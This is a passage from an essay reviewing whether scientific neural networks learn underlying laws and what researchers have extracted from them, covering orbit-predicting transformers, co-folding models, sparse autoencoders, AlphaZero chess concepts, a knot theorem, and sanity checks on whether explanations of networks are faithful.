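Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the trouble to the 7,000 bins. At the start of training, a transformer treats neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. In Vafa's trained network, they could recover a coordinate from the internal representation of its bin with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circle came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly cannot accurately calculate the distances on which gravity depends.

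They therefore trained new transformers on coordinates written as ordinary numbers. When a network predicted many steps in a row, small errors built up quickly, and simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off. Adding a little random noise to the past positions during training mostly fixed this. The new networks predicted orbits better than the best ones that used bins.

But the networks still hadn't learned Newton's law. A network that received the last 100 positions represented the orbit as an ellipse. Linear probes could read the ellipse's length, width and orientation from the network's activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but could read the force less accurately (R² of about 0.9). Kepler likewise described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

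Liu and colleagues then let the network see only the last two positions. Two points aren't enough to fit an ellipse, but they are enough for a step-by-step calculation:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

Δt is the time between positions and a is the acceleration due to gravity. Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line at constant speed, so the network has to compute a to predict the curved path correctly. Probes could now recover the force with an R² of about 0.999, while the R² for the ellipse dropped to about 0.9.

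The network given 100 positions, which represented ellipses, predicted more accurately than the network given two, which represented forces. A curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, whereas errors in a step-by-step calculation add up. Choosing the more accurate network would have meant rejecting the one that represented forces. This is the clearest evidence that accuracy alone cannot show whether a network has learned the underlying law.

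It is less clear that the method could find a law nobody knows. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only a position and a velocity. They also gave every simulated star the same mass. If the masses had differed, two positions would have given the planet's velocity but not the strength of the star's pull. Liu and colleagues concede that researchers have to know what they are looking for before they can probe for it. They also speculate that a network that represents forces would handle unfamiliar cases better than one that fits ellipses.

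Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and tried other changes. In one version, the network worked with each planet's position relative to its star, and extra training encouraged its internal representation of the planet to change in step with the planet's movement. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 25 known forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, the averages were 0.41 and 0.27. The changes helped, but a cosine of 0.54 corresponds to an error of 57 degrees, and the comparison uses only one original training run per version.

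Christou and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts conserved angular momentum, which depends on a planet's mass, its distance from the star and its sideways speed, and stays constant on a real orbit. The version of the network that predicted positions most accurately had less than a third of the squared error of a simpler version, but the angular momentum in its forecasts drifted about a third more.

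They had more success with video of swinging pendulums. Their physics-based version decoded the pendulum's position and speed from two images, then used learned equations of motion to calculate what happened next. For a pendulum slowed by friction, this reduced the error in acceleration from 10.12 to 0.41 radians per second squared. With a longer rod, the error rose to 2.74, still far below the ordinary network's 9.91. The equations had the right general form, but the network had learned them for one pendulum and received no information about the change in rod length.

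### Gas flows and weather

Planetary orbits are much simpler than most systems that scientists want to predict. Internò and colleagues also applied linear probes to networks that predict simulated gas flows, which are somewhat more like weather. For a turbulent layer of gas, simulated at cooling rates the network had not seen, they found that internal energy E and pressure P were related by E ≈ 1.48P. The correct coefficient is 1.5. This is less impressive than it sounds because pressure was one of the network's inputs, so the network only had to preserve it and the probe could multiply it by about 1.5.

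For the outer layers of a giant star, they obtained E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where ρ is the density of the gas and v is its speed towards or away from the star's centre. They interpret the second term as a correction for the energy of moving gas, since it has the right units, but that doesn't show that the term belongs in a formula for internal energy. In the supernova simulations, where the networks predicted poorly, the search found only a formula that made no physical sense.

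The cyclones that formed in Weyn's weather network are some evidence that it learned the underlying physics, since it must have learned something about the conditions in which they form. But a realistic storm is only weak evidence that the network has the physics right. Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* that networks can generate paths that each look plausible but together have the wrong distribution of some physical quantity, such as distance travelled or energy, because the network's typical small errors push that quantity in a particular direction. A weather network could similarly produce convincing cyclones but too few strong ones.

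Meteorologists can test weather networks more directly by starting them from conditions absent from the weather record. They might place a single patch of low pressure in an otherwise steady atmosphere and compare the network's forecast with the theory of how such disturbances grow and spread. If the forecast matches the theory, the network is unlikely to be copying a past weather pattern.

Another test is to remove the strongest cyclones from the training data and see whether the network can forecast them from what it learned about weaker storms. A network might pass the test with the artificial disturbance and fail this one, just as a network that predicts periods well between radius 1 and radius 4 may go wrong at radius 16. Extrapolation matters a great deal in practice because the most destructive storms are rare and some future storms may be stronger than any on record.

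### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 is a co-folding model, a program that predicts the shape of a protein together with the molecules attached to it. Given a protein's amino acid sequence and the chemical structure of a small molecule, such as a drug, co-folding models predict the position of every atom in both. The small molecule is called a ligand, and the place on the protein where it attaches is the binding site.

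Co-folding models compete with older programs that search for a ligand's best position in a protein by estimating the forces or energies between atoms. *PoseX* (2025) reports that AI methods beat physics-based ones at cross-docking, which means fitting a ligand into a protein structure measured with a different ligand attached. AI methods may therefore be better tools for finding the right position, but they may have learned where ligands usually sit in similar proteins without learning why they stay there.

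Some of their errors suggest that their grasp of the physics is incomplete. Many co-folding models use diffusion, which starts from random atomic positions and gradually refines them into a structure. *DriftLite* (2025) notes that these models tend to get the overall shape right while occasionally producing arrangements of atoms that are physically impossible. The proposed remedy is to change the probability p(x) that the model gives to a structure x:

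new probability ∝ p(x) × exp(reward)

Structures that break basic physical rules get a lower reward. If one structure has a reward of 0 and another has a reward of −3, applying the reward makes the second about 20 times less likely relative to the first than it was before. This correction would be unnecessary if training had already taught the model to obey those rules every time.

Other evidence comes from comparing a model's predictions of protein shape and ligand position. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) cites a benchmark that, according to its title, found correct ligand placement to be "decoupled from accurate protein conformation", meaning that a model can get one right without the other. In a real complex, the shape of the binding site and the position of the ligand affect each other, so a model that puts a ligand in the right place on a wrongly shaped protein may be relying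 on the complex's resemblance to known ones. But the errors could also be in parts of the protein far from the binding site, where they would hardly affect the ligand.

Researchers can test whether a co-folding model has learned the physics of binding by altering the binding site. If they replace the amino acids that hold a ligand in place with others that cannot, a model that has learned the physics should move the ligand or give a lower confidence score. If it puts the ligand back in the old position with the same confidence, it is probably relying on resemblance to its training examples. The confidence score matters because the model has to put the ligand somewhere, even if the real molecule would not bind. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill investigated whether co-folding models learn this physics in a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, and other researchers were still studying the question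 in 2026.

Drug developers may care more about knowing which predictions to trust than about whether a model has learned the underlying physics. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) calls knowing which predictions to trust a central challenge. It studied seven co-folding models and reports that predictions are more likely to be right when the predicted structures agree with one another. Users can therefore treat disagreement as a warning sign without looking inside the models. But agreement isn't evidence that the models have learned physics, since predictions that rest on the same misleading resemblance would also agree.

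OpenFold's success after retraining on a restricted set of proteins is better evidence that the network learned the underlying law, though it could have reused smaller pieces that occur in many proteins. The test covered only proteins on their own, so it doesn't show how well a co-folding model has learned what holds a ligand in place.

### Larger models

Most of the planetary tests used transformers with about 100 million parameters or fewer, and the largest AI models are far bigger. A larger network might learn the law where a smaller one failed. Liu and colleagues measured part of this effect on a simpler problem, in which small transformers had to learn the order of bins along a line from examples of waves. The error in the learned map followed the formula

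1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. More data improved the map, but doubling the number of bins meant that the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to do equally well. With 7,000 bins, the improvement slowed down as the data grew, and giving each bin a longer internal description hardly helped. Cutting the number of bins to 128 helped dramatically. In this case a better design did more than scale, although the experiment did not include very large networks.

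Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet in each of five simulated solar systems, along with the true strength of the force at ten of those positions, and asked it to fill in the rest. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them.

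Newton's law was certainly in these models' training text, so they failed to recognise that it applied, which is different from never having learned it. The test was small, and developers have since released much stronger models. A newer model might well pass, but recalling a law that people had already written down would not show that it could discover one from the data.

Freeborn suggests that larger networks may keep some of the same weakness. He argues that deep networks often track real regularities and that this counts as a kind of understanding, but a "fractured" one. It consists of many pieces that each work in a limited range of cases, whereas a scientist would want a few principles that work in all of them. If he is right, a larger network could become more accurate by adding pieces without getting any closer to a single law.

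## What scientists have learned by reverse-engineering models

Researchers have extracted formulas, biological features, chess ideas and a theorem from trained networks. Most of these were already known, partly by design, because a method that recovers a known law from one network is easier to trust on another that may contain an unknown one. King similarly argues that the rediscoveries of BACON, an early equation-finding program, mattered because they showed that part of scientific discovery could be broken into explicit steps for a machine.

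### Newton's law from the solar system

Vafa's transformer predicted orbits well, but the formulas that symbolic regression produced from its estimates of force were nonsense. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had earlier succeeded with a very different network. They used the positions of the Sun, planets and larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at half-hour intervals over 33 years. They trained the network on the first 30 years and used the last three to check it.

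The network computes the acceleration of each body *i* as

aᵢ = (Fᵢ₁ + Fᵢ₂ + …) / mᵢ

Here mᵢ is the body's mass and Fᵢⱼ is the force on it from body *j*. A small neural network computes each force from the two bodies' masses and the distance and direction between them. The forces two bodies exert on each other are always equal and opposite. Lemos and colleagues did not supply the masses, so training adjusted them along with the network's parameters until the accelerations fitted the data.

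The result was good but not excellent. The masses were off by 9.1% on average, and orbits computed with the network drifted away from the real ones after several months.

The researchers then applied symbolic regression to the part of the network that computes forces. Their program builds formulas from variables and constants using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, then keeps the more promising ones and varies them. It scores each formula by dividing the accuracy gained over a simpler formula by the complexity added.

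Suppose a network gives forces of 1, 0.26 and 0.0625 at distances of 1, 2 and 4. The formula 1/r fits poorly, giving 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The formula 1/r² gives 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, which fits much better and takes only one more multiplication. A longer formula could also reproduce the extra 0.01 at distance 2, but it would gain too little accuracy to justify its length. If the extra 0.01 is the network's error, the short formula is closer to the true force than the network is.

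This happened with the solar system. Lemos and colleagues gave the program 500 examples of the network's forces, and it tried more than a hundred million formulas. The one with the best score was

**F** = −G m₁m₂**r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement between the two bodies and r is its length. One power of r cancels, so the force falls with the square of the distance, as in Newton's law. The researchers put this formula in place of the small network and fitted the masses again. The average error in the masses fell to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits were as accurate as those computed from Newton's law with the true masses. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Venus, which has no moon.

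Lemos and colleagues had built a great deal into the network, including Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that forces act between pairs of bodies and add up. They also randomly rotated the data during training so that the network learned that direction in space doesn't matter. They say the method would not have worked without such assumptions, and Beisbart's phrase "explanation in, explanation out" fits well. But they did not build in the inverse-square relation, the product of the masses or the masses themselves. The network's starting point was roughly that of a physicist who knew Newton's laws of motion but no law of gravity.

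The data also already reflected known physics, because they came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which computes positions by fitting a model of gravity to telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements. The "analyses" on which weather networks train are made in much the same way.

Lemos and colleagues could extract the force because, unlike Vafa's transformer, their network had a part designed to compute it, so they knew where to look. This approach is close to what Posner and colleagues recommend, and quite different from interpreting an arbitrary black box.

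*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes how researchers used an earlier version of the same approach to find a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures. They found it in data from a detailed simulation, so it is still a hypothesis about the real universe.

### Sparse autoencoders

Most scientific networks have no component designed to represent a known quantity. Examining their neurons one by one does not help much, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations across many neurons.

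A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to find these directions. It takes the list of activations x from one layer of the original network and computes

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

The list f says how strongly each feature is present, and it is usually much longer than x. Each column of V is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the features. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to reduce

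‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term is small when the features rebuild the activations accurately. The other term penalises using many features at once, and the constant λ sets the penalty's weight. The directions have a fixed length of 1, so training can't lower the penalty just by making f small and V large.

A layer with two neurons might have activations of 3 and 4. An autoencoder can describe these exactly as 3 units of a feature in the direction (1, 0) plus 4 units of a feature in the direction (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 units of a single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. The single feature has the lower penalty, so the autoencoder will probably learn it if that combination of activations is common in the data.

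The autoencoder does not label its features, so people have to work out what each one means by finding what the inputs that activate it most have in common. An article in The Transmitter mentions a team that fitted a sparse autoencoder to a transformer trained on calcium imaging data, which records the activity of many nerve cells at once. The article says scientists now need "scientific models of our scientific models".

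In biology, researchers usually label features by comparing them with databases of known genes and proteins. Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford did this in 2024 with ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. They used sparse autoencoders, which Gujral's MIT study of a protein network also used. They found up to 2,548 interpretable features per layer, which matched up to 143 known biological concepts, such as binding sites. Single neurons gave at most 46 clear matches per layer, covering 15 concepts. Nearly everything the autoencoders exposed was knowledge that biologists had already put in the database. But some features responded to proteins whose entries lacked the expected label, which suggests gaps in the database that biologists could check.

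The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory, trained the model Evo 2 on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all kinds of living things. In 2025 the company Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reported fitting a sparse autoencoder to the model. Some features marked the boundaries between the parts of a gene that code for protein and the parts that cells cut out. Others corresponded to elements of protein structure. One responded to viral DNA that had inserted itself into bacterial genomes, and also to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a defence. Biologists had known all of this for years, but the training data contained no labels for it, so the model had learned it from sequence alone.

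Comparing features with databases makes this outcome likely, because researchers count a feature as a success when it matches an existing label. If a feature matches nothing, it may be a discovery or noise, and researchers can find out which only through a laboratory experiment.

In 2026 Goodfire and the company Prima Mente claimed to have found a new class of biomarker for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model. Prima Mente had trained the model on DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood, and it could help distinguish people with Alzheimer's from people without it. The companies concluded that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which they presented as the biomarker. Other laboratories can test this claim because they can measure fragment lengths without the model. But the announcement rested on the companies' own analysis, and Goodfire sells the method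 while Prima Mente develops the model. The way a clinic stores and processes blood can also change fragment lengths, so a convincing replication would need patients from clinics that had no part in the original work.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess allows a more direct test of whether people can learn something new from a network's internal activity. The first result was again the rediscovery of human knowledge. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity, although the network had learned only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then looked for concepts that people did not have.

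**Finding a concept.** They looked for positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something late in training that mattered there. For each position they took the continuation that AlphaZero's search had chosen and compared it with continuations it had considered and judged worse. They represented a concept as a vector v, a list of weights on the neurons of one layer, and required that

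v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the layer's activations along the chosen and the rejected continuation. Among the vectors that satisfy this, they looked for one that uses as few neurons as possible. If three neurons have activations of 2, 5 and 1 on the chosen line and 2, 3 and 4 on the rejected one, the vector (0, 1, 0) is enough, because 5 is greater than 3. They also looked for concepts that AlphaZero avoids, by reversing the inequality.

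Most vectors found this way are useless, since they may describe only one position. To test whether a vector's concept could be taught, Schut and colleagues collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on others. Before training, this version agreed with the final one on the best move in fewer than a fifth of the positions. It improved much more than a version trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and some of the gains would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

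To test whether each concept was new, the researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original vectors passed both tests.

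**Teaching people.** Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words or told them which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
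|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle the grandmaster moved his bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king weak enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

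This is the best evidence so far that people can learn something from the inside of a superhuman network, but it is weak. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error cannot be much below 0.3. The gain would then be less than three times its standard error, and the sample was four people.

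The researchers also did not have any grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games, a control they had used with the student network. The grandmasters' improvement may therefore have come from spending time with AlphaZero's style of play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think players at this level do so anyway. An outside group would find it hard to settle the question because Google DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games.

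It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common, and their own descriptions are tentative. By Hills's standard, a player who finds the right move more often but can't say why has at most a partial understanding. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the journalist Grace Huckins doubts that the method would work in science, which has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles and requires researchers to explain their methods to their peers.

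### What go players learned from outside

Go players had a similar opportunity on a far larger scale, and nobody extracted any concepts for them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to score each move:

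quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move scores 97. The average score hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before the programs appeared, the move that first departed from these sequences was about 0.6 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, it was only about 0.1 points worse.

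Shin and colleagues tested whether professional Go players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have reached a new sequence by move 21, so nobody could have memorised the best replies. Their replies improved even when an opponent had just departed from the best line. The increase in novelty remained after the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, so that copying one of these sequences no longer counted as original.

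A comparison before and after 2016 alone cannot show that the programs caused the change. *Computers and chess masters* cites two further studies that make this explanation more likely. Choi and colleagues found an improvement of half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release in 2017, levelling off at two points in less than two years. Younger players improved more. The other study compared players who had access to such a program with players in the Korean Army who had none. The army players did not improve significantly.

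This is stronger evidence of learning than the chess experiment provides, because it covers thousands of games, more than one group has found the effect, and one of the studies has a natural control group. It also poses a problem for the case for reverse-engineering, because the players learned from the programs' moves and estimated win rates. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that the programs are now used throughout serious study of the game, both as tutors and to review past games. A player can have a program analyze any position within seconds, as often as she likes. Few sciences offer anything similar, although a user can do much the same with a weather network by lowering the air temperature and running the forecast again.

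Both studies use a program to judge people's play. If players have picked up a harmless preference that KataGo shares, their scores may rise without their play improving. The programs are so much stronger than any human that this effect is probably small.

### Men's and women's eyes

An experiment with photographs of the retina produced knowledge that people can put into words. Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported in 2018 that a network trained on photographs from 284,335 patients could tell a man's retina from a woman's with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known this was possible and could not do it themselves. The researchers made heat maps of the areas that most influenced the network. For sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula, which are the main landmarks of the retina, but did not show what about them differs between men and women.

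In 2023, Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained their own network to recognise sex, looked at similar visualisations, and wrote down 14 differences that the pictures suggested. They then measured these differences in a separate set of photographs without using the network. Nine were statistically significant, and five of those remained significant in another new set. In men, the blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

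The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance beforehand. Their performance improved a great deal.

Doctors don't need a retinal photograph to learn a patient's sex, so the result has little practical use, but the method is valuable. Heat maps are an unreliable guide to what a network computes, but the researchers used them only to generate ideas. Nine of the 14 ideas failed at one of the two stages, and measurements of eyes support the other five. The same team made the discovery and confirmed it, so replication by others would still be useful. It is also unknown whether the network uses these five signs. The differences are modest and may account for only part of its accuracy.

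### A theorem about knots

Mathematics has produced the clearest example of new knowledge, because a proof can settle whether a suggestion is true. Duede's knot example comes from *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021), a collaboration between DeepMind and mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney.

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that stay the same when one moves the string without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot, measured in a certain curved geometry. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. The two kinds come from different branches of mathematics, but the team suspected an undiscovered connection between them.

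They computed both kinds for large collections of knots, including about 1.7 million with up to 16 crossings, and trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. The network was right for 78% of new knots, compared with 25% for guessing, and was never off by more than 2, so the signature and the geometric measurements were related in some way.

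To find out what it was, they gave each input *i* an attribution score:

rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ| over all the knots

The score measures how much the network's loss, L, changes when the value of an input, xᵢ, changes slightly, so an input that the network ignores scores zero. The three inputs that scored highest describe the shape of a tube around the knot. They are λ, which describes the loop that runs along the tube, and the real and imaginary parts of μ, which describes the loop that runs around it. A new network given only these three numbers did about as well as the original.

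The mathematicians then did something that the network had not done. They combined the three numbers into one quantity, which they called the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ)

Re means the real part of a complex number. Geometrically, a path that leaves the short loop at a right angle and runs straight ahead over the surface of the tube eventually meets the short loop again. By then it has gone once along the knot minus some multiple of the short loop, and that multiple is the slope. The slope is roughly twice the signature, and a linear model that used the slope alone scored 78%, matching the network.

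The team conjectured that the difference between the two is never much larger than the volume:

|2σ − slope| < c₁ vol + c₂

where σ is the signature and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Several large datasets supported this, but it was false. The mathematicians constructed counterexamples from special braids. They looked again at the attribution scores, picked out another geometric quantity that had scored highly, the injectivity radius inj, and proved that for some constant c

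|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol / inj³

for every knot with this kind of geometry. If the radius halves, the permitted difference becomes eight times as large, but the radius is rarely very small in practice. The theorem is one of the first to connect the geometric and algebraic invariants of knots.

The false conjecture shows why the proof matters, because it held for millions of knots but failed on a kind that random sampling would hardly ever produce.

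The team also worked on a conjecture about symmetry that had been open for 40 years. It states that one can calculate certain polynomials from certain large graphs without knowing the labels on the graphs' points and lines. A network could predict the polynomials from the unlabelled graphs, and the parts of the graphs it relied on most contained an unexpectedly large share of one type of connection. This led the mathematicians to a new way of splitting each graph into two pieces. They proved that one can compute the polynomial from the pieces, though they still used the labels to choose the split. Proving a further conjecture, that every split of this type gives the right answer, would settle the old problem. They checked this conjecture by computer on more than three million graphs but did not prove it.

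DeepMind has an obvious interest in showing that its methods are useful to mathematicians, but that matters little here because the theorem would be true even if the story of its discovery were exaggerated. It is less clear how much the network contributed. Once someone had thought of dividing λ by μ, a straight-line fit would have been enough, but nobody had thought of it even though mathematicians had studied the field intensively for decades.

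### Rediscovery, hypothesis and confirmed discovery

Newton's law, the human concepts in AlphaZero and nearly all the features in the protein and genome models are rediscoveries. They show that networks can represent things people would recognise and that the methods can sometimes find them. In each case, the researchers could tell they had succeeded by comparing the result with a known answer, so these rediscoveries don't show that the methods would find something nobody recognises.

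The dark-matter formula, the Alzheimer's biomarker and the unproved conjecture about graphs are specific new hypotheses about the world or mathematics, and evidence from the model alone cannot confirm them.

The theorems are confirmed discoveries, and the five differences between men's and women's retinas are too, with slightly less certainty. The evidence for both no longer depends on the model. The chess concepts are hard to classify because nobody has stated them in a form that could be true or false, though the grandmasters may have gained skill from them.

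The confirmed discoveries came from some of the simplest tools. Davies and colleagues asked which inputs mattered, and Delavari and colleagues looked at images showing where a network was sensitive. People then supplied the idea and tested it by other means. The methods that go deepest into a network's internal activity, concept vectors and sparse autoencoders, have so far produced mostly rediscoveries, along with a promising experiment on four people. If other laboratories find the same pattern of DNA fragments in new Alzheimer's patients, the case for studying networks' internal activity will be much stronger.

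## Can an explanation of a model be trusted?

When Goodfire and Prima Mente announced their Alzheimer's biomarker, they claimed that the lengths of DNA fragments help to identify the disease and that their model relies on those lengths. The second claim is harder for other laboratories to check. Suppose the model instead responds to a DNA sequence that is more common in short fragments. An explanation based on length would make sense to biologists and match nearly all the model's outputs, but it would misdescribe the computation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what the model computes.

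### Explanations of untrained networks

Researchers can test an explanation method by applying it to both a trained network and a network with random weights. The random network has learned nothing, so the two explanations should look quite different. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard statistics, they found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotion in the photograph, because they tested a great many spots without correcting for chance matches.

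In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this kind of test. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and measured how much the saliency maps changed. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

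Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed.

Some other methods gave maps that looked convincing for a reason that a small example makes clear. The gradient method scores each pixel by ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the network's score for a category and xᵢ is the pixel's brightness. Other methods multiply this by xᵢ. For a model with two pixels,

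S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

the gradient scores are w₁ and w₂, and the multiplied scores are w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. If the second pixel is black, x₂ is 0 and its multiplied score is 0 whatever the weight. Such maps therefore trace the picture even when the weights are random. In one of the tests, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the plus and minus signs of the scores no longer had anything to do with the original ones.

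The test also has limits. When a picture contains a single object, almost any map will highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this version. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that the maps of a new image network changed greatly when its weights were random. A map that passes the test depends on the weights, but it may still misrepresent how the network uses the image.

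Sparse autoencoders, which produced the protein and genome features, have done less well in the comparison. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted them to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model describe each feature from the texts that activated it most. They then tested whether that model could use the description to recognise which words activated the feature. In the larger models, the scores for the random copies were often close to those for the trained ones. A control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared scored near chance.

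The descriptions of the random networks were accurate but trivial. One feature responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find the word. In trained networks, features in the deeper layers responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues therefore claim that the usual score doesn't capture this difference, not that sparse autoencoders fail. They also note that, in chess, other researchers found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

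The same reasoning applies to biology. A feature that responds to one short DNA sequence is weak evidence that a genome model has learned anything, because an untrained model might have it too. A feature that responds to inserted viral DNA with many different sequences is better evidence.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders can find features that researchers already know are there. They made artificial activations by combining 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them found only 7–9% of the features and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features the autoencoders found were common ones.

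They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of making precise changes to a model's behaviour. Ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The result is weaker evidence against autoencoders in the case of one restricted version, which let each feature's direction move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. Two random directions in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so 37 degrees leaves considerable room to learn.

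### Several explanations of one network

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one doesn't help choose among explanations that fit the trained network equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence could single out one value for it, and explanations of networks often aren't identifiable in this sense.

The two-neuron network that outputs 1 only when exactly one input is on uses h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) to compute

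y = h₁ − 2h₂

It checks that at least one input is on but not both. Another network gets the same answers differently:

h₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₄ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₃ + h₄

Here h₃ is 1 when only the first input is on, and h₄ is 1 when only the second is on. The two networks have identical outputs, so only their internal activity can distinguish them. When both inputs are on, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, while h₃ and h₄ are both 0.

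Looking inside is less conclusive if a larger network contains both methods:

y = ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄)

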